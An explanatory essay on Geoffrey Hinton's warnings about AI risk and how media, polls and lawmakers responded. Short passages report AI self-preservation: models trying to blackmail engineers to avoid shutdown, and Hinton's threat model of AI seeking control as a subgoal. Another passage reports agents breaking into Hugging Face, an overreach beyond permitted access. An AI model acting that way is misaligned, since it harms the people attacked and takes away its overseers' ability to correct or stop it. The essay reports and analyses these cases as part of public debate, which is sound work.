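# Geoffrey Hinton's influence on public and policy concern about AI risk

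## Who is Geoffrey Hinton, and why did his warning carry weight?

Geoffrey Hinton (born in London in 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He has spent most of his working life on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's artificial intelligence, and from 2013 to 2023 he also worked for Google. In May 2023 he left the company and began to warn publicly that AI could escape human control and end human life. He has continued to do so in newspapers, on television and before legislators. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. People who want governments to act on AI often cite him. It is much harder to establish whether he is the reason they worry, and part of the answer lies in his career before the warnings.

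### The career behind the nickname

A neural network learns from examples. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. To train a network to recognise cats, an engineer feeds it a photograph, lets signals pass through the connections to produce an answer, and compares that answer with the correct one. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the error, calculates how much each connection contributed to it, and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce it. After millions of corrections, the network can label photographs that were not among its examples. The engineers never write down what a cat looks like, so they cannot be sure beforehand exactly what the network will learn.

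Hinton took up the idea in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in it and his own supervisor preferred the rival approach of programming machines with explicit rules. The 1986 paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular, but he did not invent the method. He credits the basic idea to Rumelhart, and other researchers had proposed versions of it in the 1970s. Also in 1986, Hinton proposed a way for a network to predict the next word in a sequence. In *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News described this as the foundation of today's language models, the programs behind chatbots. Interest in neural networks later faded for the better part of a decade, but Hinton kept working on them.

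In 2012, Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever (later chief scientist of OpenAI), entered their neural network AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed about 15% of the time, while the runner-up missed about 26%. After AlexNet's win, most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. The three formed a small company, which Google bought in 2013 for $44 million, and Hinton went to work at Google.

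In 2018 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the Turing Award, the nearest thing computing has to a Nobel Prize. Journalists call the three of them the "godfathers of AI", and often call Hinton alone "the godfather of AI". The title overstates his role a little, since AI as a field is older than his work in it. LeCun thinks Hinton is wrong about the danger of AI.

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield in October 2024 for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize came too late to explain why people listened to his warning in 2023, but it let reporters call him a Nobel laureate afterwards. Within days of the announcement, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) presented his inventions and his warnings as a single story. The committee had awarded the prize for his inventions, without judging his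 forecasts.

### Leaving Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times published an interview in which Hinton said he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He was 75 and had been a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He said that a part of him now regretted his life's work, a qualification Fortune's headline left out, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Prakash (2023), covering the interview the same day in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, highlighted his more immediate worries, that fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true and that AI would take jobs involving more than "drudge work". Hinton also had a larger fear about control, and said companies should not scale their systems up further "until they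 have understood whether they can control it".

The Times article also led some readers to think that he had quit in order to attack Google. Hinton corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which had "acted very responsibly". Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, thanked him for a decade of contributions. Hinton's warning was a judgement about where the technology was going rather than whistleblowing, since he disclosed no secrets.

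He had come to that judgement late. In 2018 he still said that future AI would know a good deal about what people want but was "not going to replace you". In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted.

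One reason he gave for the switch was that many copies of one network can each learn something different and share it at once. In another report, Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them has learned it. He had also long assumed that the brain must learn better than any computer model. In 2022 he published a training method meant to be closer to biology, and working on it persuaded him that backpropagation would beat anything modelled on the brain, according to a comment on the essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*. The comment cites an interview he gave to his university. Two days after the Times article, he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm", as MIT Sloan reported. Later that month he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence declaration that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside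 pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton warns partly about misuse, in which people with bad intentions use AI for cyberattacks or to design viruses, and partly about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. An AI agent with a large goal will work out intermediate steps, or subgoals, and Hinton fears that staying switched on and taking control are useful steps towards almost any goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that nobody meant that, but a system so far ahead of people might often take control anyway because that gets things done. Hinton first put the odds at 10%, with no date attached. In December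 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported. By July 2025 his estimate was 20% within twenty years, though for "catastrophic harm" rather than extinction, according to the summary that accompanies Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026, when the BBC asked him about a forecast of extinction within a decade, he said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

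### Earlier alarms

Other famous people had warned about AI before Hinton did. In 2014 Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat there is. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced the public warnings of 2014 to 2018 through the press and into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos called the prestigious people who issued them "expanding experts", and wrote that their standing in their own fields was beyond doubt but their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended that policymakers bring them in.

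Hinton was the kind of person Galanos had found missing. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already been warning for years, but Hinton, unlike Russell, had more or less built the systems that people were suddenly using. Still, Hinton's expertise cannot be the whole reason he got a hearing. Galanos found that warnings from a physicist and a businessman had influenced official documents in three jurisdictions, so fame alone was already enough to get one.

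Hinton's expertise changed how people told the story. Two days after his resignation, The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) opened with a list of prominent people who had raised alarms, from Musk to Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, and presented Hinton as someone who had helped build the technology he feared. Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for the New Yorker, similarly said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that he had kept working when nobody thought the technology would succeed and had "ultimately been proven right". The idea that AI's inventor was frightened of it spread widely. The radio reporter Bobby Allyn (2023) played a recording of the rapper Snoop Dogg telling a conference in Beverly Hills, without naming Hinton, that "the old dude that created AI" had said it was not safe.

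Hinton's warning also carried weight because he had changed his mind. He was speaking against his own life's work, which made vanity or professional rivalry an unlikely motive. The public would have learned little from the same warning by a lifelong critic, who would have called AI dangerous anyway. Hinton's resignation was weaker evidence of his sincerity than it looked at the time. He was 75, had sold a company for $44 million and left on good terms, so he did not give up very much. But he no longer had an employer to protect or promote, unlike most people with his knowledge of the field.

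### How far the expertise reaches

Hinton is, on this evidence, sincere and well informed about neural networks, but that doesn't settle whether he is a good guide to the fate of humanity. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* (2023) considers how far to trust him and his fellow prizewinners. It credits them with backing neural networks, correctly, when most of the field did not. But it argues that they did so largely because the networks resembled the brain, which is probably not why they work. It adds that they had done little cutting-edge work in the previous five years and, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee how fast AI would speed up. The author would still give the pioneers' views more weight than most other people's, but would trust any single expert on this question far less than a physicist on the power of an atomic bomb, since nobody has a record of forecasting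 superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly every mental task). When a friend came to worry about AI because of what Hinton said that May, the author thought he had changed his mind too much.

Hinton's warning contains several claims, and he is not equally qualified to make all of them. He speaks with full authority about neural networks, including his claims that copies of a network can pool what they learn and that backpropagation may be a better way to learn than the brain's. His claim that such systems will come to seek control is a conjecture, though he has informed intuitions about it. Whether companies and governments will act in time is a political question, on which his Turing Award gives him no special authority.

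The complaint that Hinton is out of date has lost some force, because someone who works closely with current models has made a similar forecast. In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton about a prediction by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping its models in line with human intentions. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Critics objected that Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing and that fear might be good marketing. That objection doesn't apply to Hinton, so each man's forecast avoids a criticism made of the other's, although both forecasts are still guesses.

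LeCun's disagreement is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to settle the matter by credentials. He worked in Hinton's group as a young researcher, shared the Turing Award with him, and took charge of AI research at Facebook in 2013. He does not believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In the July 2025 interview, Hinton answered that language models already behave in worrying ways, for instance by trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. People can weigh that argument on its merits. The Turing Award cannot settle the disagreement, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all hold it. Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but two to one is a thin majority, and the two are old collaborators. LeCun's salary did come from a company with an interest in keeping the public calm about AI, but that is a reason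 to question his motives and does not show that his reasoning is wrong.

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software reads many kinds of scan well, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places and had trouble filling their radiologist vacancies. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He may be right about the direction, but anyone who had followed his advice would have made a shortage worse. He judged the technology fairly well, but assumed that hospitals, insurers, patients and the rest of a radiologist's job would adapt to it. He makes a similar assumption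 in his forecast about superintelligence.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further. He said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang also said the 10% figure was "not grounded on science", that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific, and that such talk does harm by frightening young people away from college. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang is hardly a neutral judge. He also owes Hinton something, because AlexNet ran on two Nvidia graphics cards. In 2025 the two men were among the winners of the same engineering prize.

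Hinton's predictions have not all been wrong. The main prediction of his career was that neural networks would work, and Nvidia's fortune depends on his having been right. He has misjudged timing in both directions. He expected AI to outperform radiologists too soon and, by his own account, expected general-purpose AI decades too late, which is no reason to be less concerned about its risks.

Huang has a point about the percentage, and Hinton had already conceded it in August 2026, when he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". No model or body of data produces the number, and its meaning varies. Hinton has attached it to extinction and to catastrophic harm, and Klein put it to Huang as the chance of societal collapse. The timescales are also hard to reconcile. A steady 10% risk per decade would come to 27% over thirty years, which is above the top of the range he gave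 for thirty years in 2024. He has certainly become more worried about timing. Reporting on the same BBC interview, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 said in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now ten or fewer. It also reported that he dismissed a figure of 1% as silly, which is oddly confident if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But he has never claimed the precision that such calculations require, although some of his audience has added it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) kept to the 10% he had actually endorsed, while The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) changed it to "over 10%" a few lines above the quotation that contradicts it.

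*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Guardian interview of 13 October in which Hinton replied to Huang. Hinton said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that only a few years earlier, people had dismissed the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with each other as science fiction. Now "it's all happened", he told the paper, three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

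The bus comparison rightly suggests that a danger can justify precautions without being probable or exactly measured, and it would work as well if the odds were 2%. But it assumes that somebody can tell the passengers the odds, which Huang denies. People also lose almost nothing by staying off a bus, whereas Hinton expects immense benefits from AI in medicine and does not advise forgoing it. He told the Atlantic, as Ma reported, that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

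Hinton's remark about the agents is the stronger half of his reply because it concerns something that happened. In the 2023 Times interview, he worried about people letting AI systems run the code they write, and by 2026 agents that did so were attacking another company's computers. He was right about that danger, which is enough to refute the claim about "all of his predictions". The attack does not establish his warning about extinction, because people discovered it and could investigate it afterwards, and he fears a system that would leave them no such opportunity. In the same podcast, Huang told Klein that AI laboratories should not ship models they do not control, which is close to what Hinton had asked of the companies in May 2023.

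## Did news coverage of Hinton change what the public thinks about AI risk?

News coverage of Hinton probably changed public opinion about AI risk a little, but nobody has measured the effect. In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe make people rate the danger slightly higher, but no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of Hinton's name. An American poll asked about extinction shortly before he left Google and again some months later, and found slightly less concern the second time.

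### How reporters choose their experts

Reporters were quoting Hinton long before he became worried about AI. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) analysed Canadian newspaper coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had worked on it. They found that reporters repeatedly turned to the same few computer scientists. Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and the press also relied heavily on Hinton. Stephen Hawking, the most cited critic of AI, was mentioned 71 times. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

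Dandurand and colleagues published their paper eleven days before Hinton's resignation became news. They counted him among AI's advocates, with a career stake in its success. So journalists already knew him as a source when he began to warn about AI.

The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* also found that news outlets in Britain and the United States focused on a few AI researchers. It counted mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in each country across 114 major news outlets up to September 2019. The ten most mentioned researchers received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the US, while more than half of the researchers had none.

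*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) misreports this finding by attributing the 70% to the ten scholars whom other scientists cite most. Those ten got only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the US, and the Reuters Institute found no significant link between a researcher's citations and press mentions. The best predictor was a tie to industry. On a rough estimate, researchers with industry ties got about 35 times as many mentions as the others in Britain and 21 times as many in the US. Hinton was presumably outside the sample because his university is in Toronto, but as a professor with a job at Google, he was the kind of expert reporters preferred.

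Journalists told the Reuters Institute that they return to the same sources because finding a new one takes time and the new person may not say anything usable. Some also admitted to copying quotations from other outlets, so one appearance in the press tends to lead to several more.

Hinton is easy to cover in few words. Reporters can call him the "Godfather of AI" instead of explaining backpropagation, use "Nobel laureate" to show why readers should listen, and reduce a long conjecture to "10%" for a headline. In spring 2023, before he had left Google, Fox News ran "Artificial intelligence 'godfather' on AI possibly wiping out humanity: 'It's not inconceivable'", using a remark he had made to CBS. By October 2024 a headline could call him a Nobel laureate, and in September 2026 the Chinese site 凤凰网 put the nickname and the 10% in one line. The labels have also spread well beyond the news.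 *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, a paper about planetary-scale consciousness, introduces him as "the Godfather of AI and Nobel laureate".

### How much of the coverage was about danger?

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch. Sentences about AI also featured experts and political leaders more often and linked AI more closely with danger.

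That sounds like the effect of expert warnings, but the articles stop on 31 May 2023, so only the last of the twelve months follows Hinton's resignation. The sample also excludes the New York Times, which broke the story, because of its paywall. A count of stories about extinction before and after 1 May 2023 would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

Most coverage of AI has had little to do with extinction. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reviewed the research in the essay *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study he cites, nearly 60% of British articles about AI concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies found that coverage was mostly positive and treated AI mainly as an economic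 story. Much of this research predates ChatGPT, and Nielsen grants that some outlets do play up killer robots. But if the pattern held after 2023, Hinton's warnings were a small part of the AI news that reached the public, most of which was positive.

### What the polls found

Pollsters have rarely asked the same question about AI for long, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* One exception is YouGov, which has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, four weeks before Hinton left Google, YouGov (2023) put the question to 20,810 adults. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in total. YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, after Hinton had resigned and signed the Statement on AI Risk, and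 the total was 43%. The three-point fall may be noise, but the polls would have shown a surge in concern.

The lowest of these results came seven weeks after Hinton's Nobel Prize. Between 27 November and 3 December 2024, 36% of 1,110 adults were concerned, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. The figure was 37% in March 2025, a few months after Hinton had raised his estimate to between 10% and 20%, and 43% in June, when YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adults. If Hinton's standing and estimates were driving public concern, it is odd that concern was so low soon after the prize and had hardly risen by March.

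However, earlier warnings may have raised concern before YouGov first asked about it in early April 2023. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had made headlines in late March, and Hinton had already given CBS the remark that Fox News reused.

YouGov's British polls go back further. Respondents choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7% did. Shortly after the Statement on AI Risk, YouGov (2023) found that the share had risen to 17%, while no other cause had gained. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%, and Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans answered a similar question in August 2025, and 16% chose AI and 55% chose nuclear war.

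The American think tank Pew asks a milder question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in the survey of 31 July to 6 August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has barely changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

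The timing of Pew's 14-point jump is consistent with Hinton's influence, but a national poll cannot separate his effect from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had been out for only two weeks at the time of the December survey, and millions of people tried it over the next eight months. They also heard about the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and children using AI for homework. Everybody lived through all of this at once, so there is no comparison group of Americans who encountered ChatGPT but never heard Hinton. Pew's question also covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and privacy.

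Limited evidence suggests that some of the change came before Hinton's resignation. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, asked survey participants to name three things that could wipe out humanity within a century. About 7% mentioned AI in December 2022, and about 12% did in April 2023. The group suspects that the surge of news about ChatGPT caused the increase.

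Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its polls with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The recent increase was steepest among adults under 30, and more people also expected AI to destroy jobs. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Liberals may be more willing to believe scientists, in which case Hinton could have contributed to the rise. But he had been giving the same warning since 2023, so a gap that opened later probably has a later cause, such as the politics of AI in Washington.

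By autumn 2026, the public had many other reasons to worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had linked a similar result to "warnings from industry figures". Both polls came within three months of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They also used different questions from YouGov's, so Quinnipiac's 73% can't be treated as a rise from YouGov's 43%.

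Telling a pollster that AI might end humanity is also a fairly weak form of concern. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters expect extinction and still rank other issues higher. Hinton and others may have changed what the public believes, but few Americans choose their politicians based on AI risk.

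### Experiments on messages and messengers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning better than national polls can, because the researcher decides who sees it. The best so far are three online survey experiments that two political scientists in Zurich ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They assigned participants to groups that read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its current harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

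People who read about AI's threat to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, which could be due to chance given how many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. This is good evidence that alarming coverage changes opinion, but only slightly, even when people answer right after five such stories in a row. They did not test whether a warning has more effect when it comes from Hinton than from someone less famous.

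The Existential Risk Observatory came closer to testing the effect of Hinton's news coverage, though largely by accident. In its first study, it asked 500 American and Dutch participants for their views before and after showing them news articles and videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, it repeated the exercise with seven new items, including the Fox News "godfather" article, and showed each to 50 Americans.

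The Fox News article did rather badly. About 30% of its readers added AI to their list of extinction threats or moved it up, compared with 52% for an Economist article. Their concern rose by 0.9 points on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 1.5 for both the Economist article and a CNN interview with Stuart Russell. The Observatory attributes this to the outlet, because only 55% of the participants who saw the Fox News article trusted Fox News, while more than 80% trusted the Economist or CNN. That may be right, but with 50 people per item some of the gap could be chance, and the items also differed in length, format and argument. Neither study had a control group, so some participants' answers may reflect what they noticed the researchers were interested in. Still, the nickname was not enough to make an article persuasive.

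Listening to an hour of argument may affect people more than reading a headline does. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. He gave a short talk, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

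The median overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers' answers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down, while none of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down.

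Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with that title are not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey had no control group, and one of the two people analysing the results had given the talk. It shows that an hour of argument can persuade interested newcomers, at least while they are still in the room, but most of Hinton's audience gets only a few sentences from him in a news story.

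The content of a warning may also matter more than its author. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which near-term harms raised concern more than extinction did. Isolating the effect of Hinton's name would require showing random groups the same text, attributed to him in one version and to an unknown computer scientist in another. Such an experiment would be cheap, so it is surprising that nobody seems to have published one in the three and a half years since he left Google.

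### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings like Hinton's do have an effect, but a bad one. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as disinformation and biased decisions about people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024, with Hinton in mind, that it "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). A Nature editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* made the same complaint in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

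Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the critics were right about individual readers, reading about the end of humanity should have made people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. On the whole it did not. In the second experiment, those readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance, but the difference disappeared in the third, larger experiment. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones, so most of the public already shared the priority that Mitchell and the editors of Nature were defending.

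A second version of the objection concerns institutions. The argument, as Swoboda and colleagues describe it, is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and turns politicians towards future systems, leaving present harms unaddressed. They find no evidence that such talk attracts investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They add that more money could pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, but the point about ChatGPT is still sound.

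Survey experiments cannot settle whether concern about extinction draws institutions away from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Space in the news is also limited, even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. Dandurand and colleagues thought that coverage of the pause letter had overshadowed racism, sexism and the exploitation of workers. They may be right about those weeks, but companies' own announcements took up so much of the coverage that a story about extinction may just as easily have displaced one about a product launch as one about biased software.

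## How have lawmakers and governments used Hinton's and Bengio's warnings?

Politicians have used the two men mainly as proof that the danger deserves a hearing. They have quoted both, invited both to speak and given Bengio an official job, but it is hard to find a law that passed because either man asked for it. Fewer politicians have acted on their advice against the wishes of a rich industry, because doing so can badly hurt a politician in a way that quoting a prizewinner in a speech does not.

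### Britain and Brussels in 2023

Soon after he left Google, Hinton said that the White House and others had been in touch with him. It isn't clear that anything came of these contacts. When Vice President Kamala Harris held a meeting on AI risks that week, her guests were the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lawmakers and governments did more after the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of more than 350 signatories, which included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and a Democratic congressman,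 Ted Lieu, but not LeCun.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking "very carefully" at the warning. About a week later he announced a summit on AI safety. Before the summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the warning aloud to the European Parliament. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

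Hinton and Bengio gave the cause scientific standing, and the statement probably helped, but the British government was already interested. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before they signed the statement. His government had also promised £100 million for an AI taskforce on 24 April, a week before Hinton's resignation became news. The taskforce has since become the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

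### Bengio's work and Hinton's

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. He said human-level AI, which he had once thought was decades or even centuries away, could be a few years or decades away. He also listed four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match people's, how capable the systems are, and how much they can do in the world.

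That September the two senators proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most powerful models. The plan was consistent with Bengio's testimony, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May, so Bengio deserves little credit for the idea. It never became law. Blumenthal and Hawley later wrote a narrower bill, under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote more than three years after the hearing.

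Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to review the scientific evidence. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries have nominated advisers. This is the clearest case of governments consulting either man. But the report recommends no policies, which makes it easy for governments to accept but also to ignore. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

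Hinton has taken on much less of this work. When a Canadian senator asked him which international forums mattered, he replied that Bengio could answer "much better than me" (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He told the same hearing that he was "not a policy person" and was testifying as an amateur. He sees his job as teaching the public what AI is and why it is dangerous. Bengio also speaks to the public, but often to a narrower part of it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and admitted that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

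In August 2024, Hinton and Bengio signed a letter backing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered the most expensive models regardless of how people used them and missed smaller ones that might be as dangerous. Hinton told the Canadian senators that the reasons for the veto "aren't quite clear". A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

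### Evidence to the Canadian Senate

Hinton testified to Canadian senators on 26 February 2026, the second day of their committee's study of AI's effects on Canada. He set aside two minutes of his ten-minute opening statement for the risks and used the rest to explain how language models represent the meanings of words, because he imagined that many of the senators did not know. One of them later said she had followed "maybe half".

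Several senators already knew of Hinton from the news. Sharon Burey, a physician, had first come across his work through his prediction about radiologists. Katherine Hay had heard him tell CBC Radio that humanity risks extinction unless AI has maternal instincts, and asked how a government might legislate for that. He said nobody knew whether it was even possible. Chantal Petitclerc read out a BBC interview in which he had said that only regulation can force big companies to do more safety research, and asked where Canada should start. These exchanges are direct evidence that lawmakers draw questions from Hinton's interviews, but weaker evidence that they get policies from them.

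Burey asked specifically about dangers from which humanity could not recover, and what legislators should do about them. Hinton answered with engineered viruses, corrupted elections and unemployment. On extinction, he suggested little to legislators beyond funding research. He said that nobody knows the solution and that perhaps 1% of AI researchers are working on it. He added, "I think we're toast" if nobody finds one before AI becomes more intelligent than people.

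His concrete requests concerned products already on sale, and that hour gave little support to the criticism that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. He wanted the law to make companies test chatbots thoroughly before release and report the results. Releasing one without extensive tests of whether it might encourage suicide "ought to be a crime", he said. Since Canada is too small to impose such rules alone, he advised it to act with Europe, South Korea and others, so that American companies would have to meet their rules or sell different chatbots in different markets. He also passed on a suggestion from Bill Gates that governments tax AI agents that replace workers, to protect tax revenue.

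Hinton declined to answer questions about data sovereignty and about blocking unregulated chatbots at the border, saying he was not an expert. When he called himself an amateur at policy, Senator Gigi Osler kindly replied that nobody at the table would call him an amateur at anything, but he had described his limits accurately. He was less careful when he suggested that the real purpose of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had probably been to collect data for corrupting elections. Remarks like that won't help him with the Republicans whose votes an American bill needs.

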